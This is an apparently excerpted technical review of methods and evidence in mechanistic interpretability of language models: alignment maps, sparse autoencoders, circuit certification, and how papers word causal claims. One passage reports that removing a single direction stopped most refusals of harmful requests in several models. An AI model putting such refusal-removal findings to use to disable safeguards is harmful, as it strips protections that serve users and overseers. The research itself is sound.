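
The evidence from language models concerns the map between activations and variables. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables only to sets of individual units. Distributed alignment search, the method at the centre of the dispute over subspace patching, allows a variable to be spread over many units. It applies an alignment map $\phi$ to the activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two runs, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to recover ordinary activations. The map is usually a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction requires only that it be invertible.

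Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further limits on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs it. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
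- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

In a simplified version of the argument, $\phi$ is a lookup table. Every input has its own activation vector, so $\phi$ can give each vector one coordinate that holds the value of the algorithm's variable and others that identify the input. Swapping the first coordinate between two inputs usually creates a combination that belongs to no real input, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send it anywhere, including to an activation vector that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists, so the map can carry out the whole algorithm itself.

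The assumptions are fairly mild. The paper proves that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a language model may be unable to make some tokens its top choice, but this seems rare in practice. More importantly, the theorem only establishes that such a map exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs.

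Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. In their first task, a network had to decide whether $x_1 = x_2$ has the same answer as $x_3 = x_4$, where each $x_i$ is a list of four numbers. With a flexible non-linear map, made from a small invertible neural network, algorithms that compute these equalities fitted every layer of the trained network nearly perfectly. With rotations or similar linear maps, the algorithms fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, as earlier research had found, so only the linear maps suggested that the equalities are located in the early layers. The most flexible maps reached an IIA above 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

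However, one algorithm, which copies $x_1$ into a variable and then computes the answer, stayed around 50 per cent under every map. The paper attributes this to a map with too little capacity, which may be right, but the freedom the theorem guarantees was still not fully available in practice.

They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm uses one variable, whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, to choose the answer. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. With the most flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the first step. The map also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though the alignment was worse after training than before. A network with random weights doesn't identify indirect objects, so its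 near-perfect score must come from what the map learned.

This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. It also suggests testing any map on a random network as a control, as Heap and colleagues did with autoencoder labels. Another check is to test the map on sentences with different names from those used to train it. IIA was low in that test, so the map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a variable for their order. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that researchers should study such questions in connection with generalisation and prediction.

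### Testing the restriction to linear maps

The obvious reply is to forbid flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't carry over if $\phi$ must be linear, and Muratore and Mathis keep to linear maps for this reason. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as a good measure's scores should.

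Restricting the maps to linear ones is justified if networks store the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, which a linear map could miss. Comparing how well different maps fit can't show how the variables are stored, because choosing a kind of map already involves an assumption about that. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis in the Pythia case, but say they cannot formalize that intuition. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too learned part of the task.

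A later study tested whether linear maps are safe. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start from two directions that have nothing to do with each other. One separates inputs by some property, such as whether a sentence has a masculine or a feminine subject. The other changes the output when someone pushes along it, for example from "is" to "are". A linear map can connect them. Let $d$ and $s$ be an activation's positions along the two directions, assumed perpendicular, and let $\phi(d, s) = (d,\; s - cd)$ for some constant $c$. Swapping in the first coordinate from a source input with position $d'$, and then undoing the map, gives

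$$(d,\; s - cd) \;\to\; (d',\; s - cd) \;\to\; \big(d',\; s + c(d' - d)\big).$$

The subject's gender now shifts the verb's number by $c(d' - d)$, though the network never uses one to compute the other. For this to look like the effect of a real variable, $c$ must be large enough that swapping between the two groups changes the answer, and small enough that swapping within a group doesn't. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can meet both conditions whenever the groups are separated well enough.

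Allowing only rotations reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If both inputs start at the same $s$, a rotation moves $s$ by at most half of $d' - d$, as in the two-number network with activations $(x, 0)$, whereas $c$ can be arbitrarily large. The study includes a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter assumptions.

In the experiments, the researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activations, then applied a general linear map to just two of the coordinates. That was enough to make Pythia-1B appear to choose singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones, a rule that English speakers don't follow.

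Nobody would propose that rule, so finding it does little harm. The second case is more worrying because it involves a mechanism that a published benchmark had suggested was plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store a variable for whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing that variable's value in $27 + 64$ with its value from $18 + 11$, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

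The researchers then moved activations to every part of the two-dimensional space they had found with the map and recorded the outputs. Additions with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, sentences already lay in the region that produces their verb form. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions linked to carrying, accuracy on additions fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after deleting random pairs of dimensions.

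The deletion is good evidence that the model can add without these dimensions, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated, and the drop was slightly larger than expected from the random deletions. The map of outputs adds independent support. The same information about carrying could also be linked to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which no account of carrying would predict.

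Requiring a linear map makes a high IIA somewhat informative, but it assumes something about how the network stores information, and it can still produce false variables. It also doesn't guarantee a unique mapping. Méloux and colleagues used the strictest option, with no learned directions, and still found 159 mappings. A researcher who reports a high IIA should name the kind of map used and show that it fails on a random network, works on new content, and keeps activations close to those that ordinary inputs produce.

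### Dictionaries that divide the same activations differently

An alignment map begins with a variable that somebody has proposed. Sparse autoencoders don't require that choice, but the units they find in the same model vary from one autoencoder to another, so no one set can be assumed to be the network's own. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) showed this variation between autoencoders of different sizes, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) showed it between autoencoders that differed only in the random seed.

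The effect of dictionary size follows partly from the training objective, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the active entries. Suppose a model represents "red" along a unit vector $d_1$ and "square" along a perpendicular unit vector $d_2$, and a red square produces the activation $d_1 + d_2$. A dictionary with only these two directions rebuilds the activation perfectly, with both entries at 1 and a penalty of 2. A larger dictionary can add a third direction, $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which rebuilds the same activation by itself at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. If red squares are common, training will favour an entry for "red square", whether or not the network treats red squares as a unit.

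These two dictionaries don't conflict, because anyone can translate "red square" into "red" and "square". Random seeds raise a harder problem, because training can reach different solutions that score about equally well. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, autoencoders that scored the same on variance explained recovered very different shares of the true directions.

Researchers may not need a learned dictionary. One argument for dictionaries was that circuits made of their entries are much smaller than circuits made of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges this with tests on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each MLP, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. When Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons inside the MLP, the neuron circuits became about 100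 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance then made them about as small as the dictionary circuits. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the behaviour. So this model's behaviour on this task has two similarly compact descriptions with different parts.

In the same study, the researchers repeated the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, using the instruction-tuned version of the model. They traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to those Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in Claude Haiku 3.5. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing or amplifying the "state" group didn't change the top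 answer, but intervening on the other five groups did.

The agreement is encouraging because it suggests that descriptions with different parts can share the same steps. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand for their meaningful descriptions, which makes a familiar story easier to find. The comparison also uses two different models, so it doesn't show that neurons and dictionary entries lead to the same account of either one. A better test would trace both kinds of circuit in one model and check whether they predict the same outcomes for the same interventions.

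### Whether science tolerates the ambiguity

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several theories and doesn't decide between them. Méloux and colleagues mention an example from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a moving body with different basic quantities but give the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient and don't see having both as a problem. Many philosophers of science also accept that a complex system can have several good explanations, which serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Perhaps interpretability researchers should accept this too, particularly if they only want to predict or control a model.

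The comparison with mechanics works only for descriptions that can be translated into each other, such as the two XOR formulas related by De Morgan's laws. "NOT $p$" and "$q$ AND NOT $p$", by contrast, predict different outputs when both units are 0, and deleting a real carry variable should affect the output. A physicist with two theories that predicted different results for an easy experiment would run the experiment. Appealing to different purposes doesn't help either, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose fixed.

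Interventions on a network are easy to run, but there are too many to run them all. A layer of just 100 units, each either on or off, has about $10^{30}$ possible states. Méloux and colleagues also cite results suggesting that some questions about circuits are too hard to compute in general. So if two descriptions of a large model fit the interventions run so far equally well, they may be equivalent, or they may differ on an intervention that nobody has run yet.

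## Claims that hold whichever description is right

Researchers can make claims without first choosing between equally good descriptions. If the right description is among the candidates, whatever is true of every candidate is also true of the right one.

In the network with three hidden units, six circuits gave the correct output when all other units were set to zero. Two of them were $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$, so no unit belongs to all six, and this evidence doesn't support the claim that $h_1$ is part of the circuit, or the same claim about $h_2$. But each of the six contains $h_1$ or $h_2$, so a researcher can claim that the circuit contains at least one of them without knowing which circuit is right. This claim also holds under a different ablation rule. When the excluded units take their values from the other input, only two circuits give the correct output, and both contain $h_1$ and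 $h_2$.

This claim tells us how to disable the behaviour. Suppose every circuit that works contains at least one unit from some set $K$. Then the network without $K$ can't be a circuit that works. Switching off $h_1$ and $h_2$ together must therefore break the network, whichever circuit is right.

The claim has to hold for every circuit that passes, not only for those already found. A researcher who had found only $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_1, h_3\}$ would wrongly conclude that $h_1$ is indispensable. Other claims, such as "the circuit consists of hidden units", hold for all the candidates only because they hold for any circuit, whether or not it passes. Joshi and colleagues use a definition of identifiability that excludes such claims. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every description in the class and a different value for other classes.

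### Concepts recovered up to order and scale

The same idea applies to learned directions. Causal representation learning is a field that assumes some underlying variables, such as the sentiment and topic of a text, produced the data, and studies when a method can recover them. Exact recovery is too much to ask, because nothing in the data determines which variable comes first or what units to measure it in. The usual goal is to recover the variables $c$ up to permutation and scaling:

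$$z = PDc,$$

where $P$ reorders the entries of $c$ and $D$ multiplies each entry by its own non-zero constant.

Suppose $c$ is (sentiment, topic), with both expressed as numbers. One method might return exactly that, and another might return $(-2 \times \text{topic},\; 3 \times \text{sentiment})$. In both results, one coordinate changes exactly when sentiment changes. Ratios of changes within a coordinate are also the same, so either result can show, for instance, that sentiment changed twice as much between one pair of texts as between another. The results differ on which coordinate comes first, whether a higher number means a higher value of the topic variable, and whether sentiment changed more than topic.

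A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee even this much. Joshi and colleagues point out that inserting any invertible transformation after an autoencoder's encoder, and undoing it before the decoder, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. An autoencoder with one coordinate for speech and one for music can therefore have the same error as one whose coordinates each mix the two. A sparsity penalty rules out some of these alternatives but not all, as the differences between random seeds showed.

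Sparse shift autoencoders, the type with a recovery guarantee that Joshi and colleagues describe, learn from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. Their guarantee holds up to permutation and scaling. A little algebra shows what they can still recover when sentiment and topic always vary together. Let a change of $s$ in sentiment and $t$ in topic shift the activations by

$$s\,d_S + t\,d_T,$$

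where $d_S$ and $d_T$ are the directions for sentiment and topic. If $s = t$ in every pair, the shift is always $s\,(d_S + d_T)$. The data determine the sum of the two directions but not how to divide it, since $d_S + u$ and $d_T - u$ fit equally well for any vector $u$. A researcher can still claim that moving along the sum reproduces the joint change. A claim about the sentiment direction alone would need pairs in which one concept changes without the other.

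How much this ambiguity matters depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification needs the weakest kind of identification, and the algebra bears this out. If a method returns $z = Ac + b$ with an invertible matrix $A$, then each coordinate may mix all the concepts, yet

$$w^\top c > k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (w^\top A^{-1})\,z > k + w^\top A^{-1} b.$$

Any linear rule that sorts texts by their true concepts $c$ has an equivalent rule in the mixed coordinates $z$. Editing one concept is harder, because adding 1 to the first coordinate of $z$ changes $c$ by the first column of $A^{-1}$, which usually alters several concepts at once. Joshi and colleagues place steering between sorting texts and editing one concept in difficulty, since it may be enough to know which subspace a group of related concepts occupies.

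### The cost of a claim in trials

A claim can be true of every remaining description and still need testing on a limited number of prompts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out how many trials a claim about a network's mechanism needs. They define a certificate as a rule for stopping the experiment at any point and asserting the claim, with probability at most $\alpha$ of doing so if the claim is false.

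The cost depends on how hard it is to distinguish the network from one for which the claim is false. Let $\theta$ be the true mechanism and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of mechanisms that would make the claim false. If $w_a$ is the share of trials that go to intervention $a$, and $P_\theta^a$ is the distribution of its results, then the information distance is

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}}\; \sum_a w_a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big).$$

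The Kullback–Leibler divergence here measures how strongly, on average, one result favours the true mechanism over a rival. The infimum selects the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum is reached by the allocation of trials that works best against that rival.

He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

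trials. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the evidence has to reach odds of about 20 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. If each trial contributes 0.01 on that scale, the experiment needs about 300 trials. The researchers also give a procedure that approaches the bound as $\alpha$ gets very small, without knowing the mechanism in advance. At $\alpha = 0.05$, their certificates for circuits cost between 3.5 and 19 times the bound.

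If some mechanism in $\mathcal{H}$ would produce exactly the same data as the true one, then $D^* = 0$, and a certificate asserts the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however many trials anyone runs. Finite experiments can therefore establish a claim only if it holds for every mechanism that those experiments can't distinguish from the true one.

He and colleagues give an example with two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without. The two behave identically if someone sets the input and reads the output two steps later. But they differ in integrated information, which measures how much influence over its own past and future states a system loses when it is cut into parts. The network with loops has 0.28 bits and the other has 0. No number of these input-output trials can establish that the first network has any integrated information, but recording one internal unit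 with a slightly unreliable sensor gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

### Why one good circuit is cheap to certify

To apply the theory to circuits, He and colleagues use interchange interventions between two prompts with different right answers, replacing the outputs of a set $S$ of attention heads at the last token. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers the answer to the prompt that supplied the values. If $\mu_S$ is the success rate, then the circuit size at threshold $\tau$ is

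$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}.$$

The rest of the network runs normally, so this "circuit size" is the number of heads that have to be swapped to change the answer reliably, not the number that take part in the computation. Three heads can therefore be enough in GPT-2 Small, although Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task has 26.

The claim "some set of at most $k$ heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time" needs only one example, which He and colleagues call a witness. Its information distance depends on the best set and not on the others. With a threshold $\tau$ and a best set that beats it by $\Delta$, it is approximately

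$$D^* \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)}.$$

A set that succeeds 94 per cent of the time has a $D^*$ of about 0.01 against a threshold of 90 per cent, so the bound is roughly 300 trials. If the set succeeds 91 per cent of the time, the bound rises to about 5,200. A claim that is barely true therefore takes many more trials to establish, even though "three heads are enough" is worded the same in both cases.

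Nobody knows beforehand which set will be the witness, so the certificate has to allow for many candidates. The witness certificate averages the evidence from all of them. Multiplying the evidence would in effect require an estimate of every candidate's success rate. With $K$ candidates, the average is at least $1/K$ of the best candidate's evidence, so its logarithm is at most $\log K$ below the best candidate's. The certificate requires log evidence of about 3, and for 1,471 candidates, $\log K$ is about 7.3.

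In the language models, multiplying took between 5 and 143 times as many interventions as averaging. The saving comes mainly from testing whether any candidate passes instead of measuring them all. Much of it doesn't depend on the new statistic, since a standard correction for testing many candidates took 0.7 to 1.5 times as many interventions as the witness certificate. Similarly, first estimating a four-unit network's parameters took 4 to 13 times as many trials as directly testing whether its integrated information exceeded a given value, under the same assumptions.

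### Different circuit sizes behind the same accuracy

He and colleagues could compare networks that behave alike because they had exact success rates for every relevant set. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. At a threshold of 90 per cent, ten networks had a circuit size of two units, nineteen had three and one had four.

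They also tested GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture on indirect object identification. Those five shared a training recipe and differed only in random seed. The sets for the 95 per cent column come from each model's 14 most influential heads.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Size at 90% | Size at 95% | Median interventions to certify the size at 90% as an upper limit |
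|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

The circuit size is sensitive to the threshold. At 91 per cent, GPT-2 Small would already need four heads and two of the other models would need three. The success rates are more informative because they don't depend on the threshold. The best pair of heads in GPT-2 Small works less than half the time, while the best pair in every other model works more than 90 per cent of the time.

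He and colleagues also tested the usual practice of measuring candidates on a batch of prompts and reporting whether any candidate passes. When the best set fell short of the threshold by half a percentage point, this method wrongly reported success 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000, because with so many candidates, one is likely to pass by luck. The witness certificate made no such error in 3,600 audits.

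### The audit of 223 claims

Larger models have too many sets of heads to tabulate, so He and colleagues audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: indirect object identification, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. They then registered claims of the form "at most $k$ heads are enough", and how much testing they expected each claim to need, before running the interventions that would test them.

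The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89 per cent of the time. Every certified set also passed on a separate sample of prompts. This second check matters because the 5 per cent error limit applies to each claim separately, not to all 220 together.

The researchers registered a claim only if a set in the pilot had beaten the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points, so they expected nearly all the claims to be true. The high success rate therefore doesn't measure how often interpretability claims in general are true. The audit's main achievement was to establish the registered claims with a known error rate and a roughly predictable amount of resources.

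The claim that no smaller set would do is universal, and showing it takes far more work because the experiment has to rule out every smaller set. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it took 100 interventions to certify that three heads are enough to switch the answer about a capital, and 331,456 to certify that no pair is enough. The researchers could certify an exact size in six of the 16 combinations. For capitals, the size was two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions, although all three models were almost perfectly accurate.

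The audit also covered refusal. In the five models that refused most of the harmful requests, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to certify that removing some direction stops more than 90 per cent of refusals. After the removal, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65 to 91 per cent before. A response counted as a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens, so the result doesn't show how helpful the other responses were.

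None of these certificates establishes what the model's components represent. The two prompts in the name task contain the same names and differ only in which one occurs twice. The swapped heads might carry the identity of the repeated name, its position or the answer itself, and the swap would change the answer in the same way in all three cases.

A certificate that one set is enough also doesn't establish uniqueness, since other sets may be enough too. He and colleagues write that 200 queries certify that refusals "depend on one direction", but their certificate shows only that at least one direction has the stated effect. In the smaller GPT-2 models, they found that only one pair of heads passed at 90 per cent, but they learned this by testing every pair. Even identifying the heads that matter doesn't establish what those heads compute.

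They also say that the method applies unchanged to learned subspaces. That is true of the statistics, but a certificate is only as informative as the intervention behind it. The false carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B could probably get a valid certificate too, because swapping it changes the answers.

### Whether differing circuits do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different parts also work differently. The model had to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", it should write "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. The rule is the same whatever the words are, so a circuit for rare words shouldn't need to work differently from one for common words.

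An algorithm repeatedly removed the connections with the least effect on the output. Running it three times on each of five Pythia models under each of five conditions produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared on average 38.5 per cent of the connections that appeared in either, and two circuits from different bands shared 36.6 per cent. Word frequency therefore made a small difference, but repeating the search within the same band changed most of the circuit.

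The researchers next looked at the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits. Connections specialised for rare words, for example, should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, adding one condition's own connections to those common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was between 81 and 97 per cent of the gain on the condition the connections came from.

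The connections that all the circuits share can leave out part of the mechanism. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy. Connections common to at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent in every model above 70 million parameters. As the toy network's six circuits show, this can happen when a network has interchangeable parts. Different searches may keep different ones, so the connections common to all the circuits may include none of these parts, even though every circuit needs one of them.

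To check that the method doesn't always find similarity, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. With one cue, the correct answer had to be copied from the prompt, and with another, it came from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six models. In those models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the method can detect real differences.

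A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer. One of five models had a small but statistically significant advantage for the band a circuit came from. In the copying task, all five models had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. The researchers attribute the copying advantage to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they set the removed activations to zero. But zero ablation reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, so there was little room for an advantage to appear.

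These results strongly support the claim that the circuits are interchangeable across word frequencies on this task. The title's claim of "one mechanism" is stronger. The circuits $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$ would also transfer perfectly, because each gives the right output on both inputs, but they locate the computation in different places. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't settle whether a model really contains several routes or whether the search just keeps an arbitrary part of a larger one.

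They also replaced activations at the last token with activations from a run on a different frequency band. At the layer where this swap worked best, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models. In three of the five models, that was the final layer. By then the network has mostly computed its answer, so a swap would transfer the answer regardless of how the earlier layers had produced it.

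The better evidence for a shared mechanism is that certain attention heads recur. Some attend to the preceding token, while others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current sequence and copy what came next. Both kinds were common among the heads shared by all conditions, and in the 1-billion-parameter model the shared heads included every induction head. A claim about the role of these heads depends much less on the choice of circuit than a list of connections does.

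### Comparing networks without interpreting them first

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* examines whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if they describe exactly the same networks. Researchers could therefore establish interpretive equivalence even while several descriptions of each network remain possible.

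The proposed test, Congruity, compares two models, $A$ and $B$, as follows:

1. Make a variant of $A$ by altering components that don't belong to its circuit for the task. The variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Check whether $A$'s activations are at least as close to its variant's as to $B$'s. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same with the roles of $A$ and $B$ reversed, and repeat the whole procedure $n$ times.

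If $s$ counts how often a model was at least as close to its own variant, out of $2n$ comparisons, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

When the models use the same algorithm, a model should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is about 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

The researchers first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They designed six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and sorting compared with counting scored 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect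 how similar two algorithms are, which makes intermediate values hard to interpret.

They then compared models on indirect object identification, where earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. If the Pythia models share an algorithm, a researcher could study the 160-million-parameter model and apply the interpretation to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

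This second test is less convincing than the first. Models in a family also share training data and many design choices, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. A harder test would use two models from one family with different algorithms, or two from different families with the same one. The method also needs a circuit for each model to identify which components can be safely altered. If the circuit leaves out a backup component, the altered "variant" may no longer compute the answer in the same way. Congruity can therefore be measured without choosing an interpretation, but the result still depends on whether the circuits are complete.

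### Whether prediction and control are enough

Some researchers would say that identifying a mechanism is the wrong goal. In 2025 Nanda and others argued that researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate aim, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues call this a pragmatic criterion. People who use a direction that reliably controls refusal, or a probe that catches harmful requests, may not need to know whether it corresponds to a variable the network itself uses.

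There are good reasons for this position. Reconstruction error, sparsity and labelling scores can look good when a method has found little of interest, whereas a method that succeeds at a useful task has at least accomplished something. Joshi and colleagues themselves cite work in which concepts extracted from a chess program helped grandmasters improve. Munigety's alarm for errors in customer replies would save the same amount of money whatever its features represented.

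Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out internal explanations that predict success on the first and failure on the second. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. The probe on $h_3$ in the toy network passed every test on the available data, but someone who knew how the network was wired could have predicted that the probe would fail on (1, 0) and (0, 1).

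The reply doesn't show that every user needs this knowledge. A team can and should test its probe directly on the new kind of text, because identifiability results rest on assumptions that may also fail there. The knowledge is most useful when the team can't run that test, for instance because the case it worries about is rare or hasn't happened yet.

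## How papers word the limits of their claims

A team that can't test a probe on the case it worries about has to rely on what other researchers have written. The team may expect the probe to work on new kinds of text if those researchers wrote that the model "encodes" harmfulness, but will probably want to check if they wrote that a classifier predicted the labels on 2,000 prompts. Two surveys from 2026 compare such wording with the evidence behind it.

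### How far the verbs outrun the methods

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and gave each claim two scores from 1 to 3, for the three levels of Pearl's ladder. The method score reflects what the procedure can establish. Probing scores 1, patching and ablation score 2, and tests of necessity or uniqueness score 3. The claim score reflects the wording. "Predicts" scores 1, "mediates" scores 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" score 3. The gap between them is

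$$\max(0,\; \text{claim score} - \text{method score}),$$

so a team that trains a probe and reports that the model "encodes" tense gets a gap of 2.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap (53.5 per cent, 95 per cent interval 44 to 63). The gap was one level in 76 claims, typically a patching result written up as "the circuit", and two levels in 23. The rate was 53 per cent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. The rate averaged 64 per cent in papers on circuit discovery and 35 per cent in applied papers.

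Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, extracted the claims and scored them. Joshi and colleagues defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, in which 84 per cent needed no correction. Seven models then scored all 186 claims using the same codebook. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for methods, above the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance for substantial agreement, and 0.56 for wording, below it. All seven models gave the same wording score for only about a third of the claims. The researchers treat the agreement as a check on consistency, not validity, because the models learned from much of the same literature.

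The headline rate falls to 47 per cent if gaps that rest only on a definite article or a conventional verb are excluded. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the true figure lies between 47 and 54 per cent, depending on the coding. That range is too narrow, because Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9 per cent of the same claims when it rescored them with one fixed prompt.

The paper's scoring codebook also conflicts with its checklist for authors. The codebook treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The codebook counts interchange interventions as interventional evidence, while the checklist counts them as counterfactual. If a researcher swaps a subspace between two inputs and writes that it "encodes" tense, the claim is therefore stronger than the evidence under the codebook but not under the checklist. The conflict supports the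 survey's broader point, since Joshi and colleagues observe that many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from".

The survey measures the strongest reading a sentence allows. "May encode" gets the same score as "encodes", and a paper that announces "the circuit" in its abstract but later allows that there may be others scores no better than one that never mentions the possibility. A gap doesn't make a finding false. One paper in the sample described its result as fully reverse-engineering an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated that result.

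### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examine whether authors state the assumptions that connect their measurements to their causal claims. Their slogan is "validation is not identification". A validation score measures how well a description did on a test. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the score to single out the claimed cause. In the network with three hidden units, for example, $\{h_1\}$ is perfectly faithful, but this singles out $h_1$ only if no other unit can do the same job. That assumption is false because $h_2$ can also do it.

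Lin and Liu list the assumptions that four common scores leave untested. Earlier examples show how each can fail.

| Score | Untested assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching | The effect travels by a route the network normally uses | Patching $(x, 0)$ along the diagonal changes a coordinate that is otherwise always 0 |
| Effect of steering with a dictionary entry | The entry is one of the network's own units and has no simpler parts | A larger dictionary has an entry for "red square" where a smaller one has "red" and "square" |
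| Interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a correspondence that was already there | A linear map produces a false variable for carrying in addition |
| Effect of ablating what a probe found | The ablation removed all of the information | Several nearly perpendicular directions reveal whether a maze cell is a dead end |

One coder examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing to see how often authors state such assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them informally. Eight used a validation score to support a causal claim, five without stating what else the claim required and three with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation and identification separate. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and stress that such a sample can't show how common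 the practice is.

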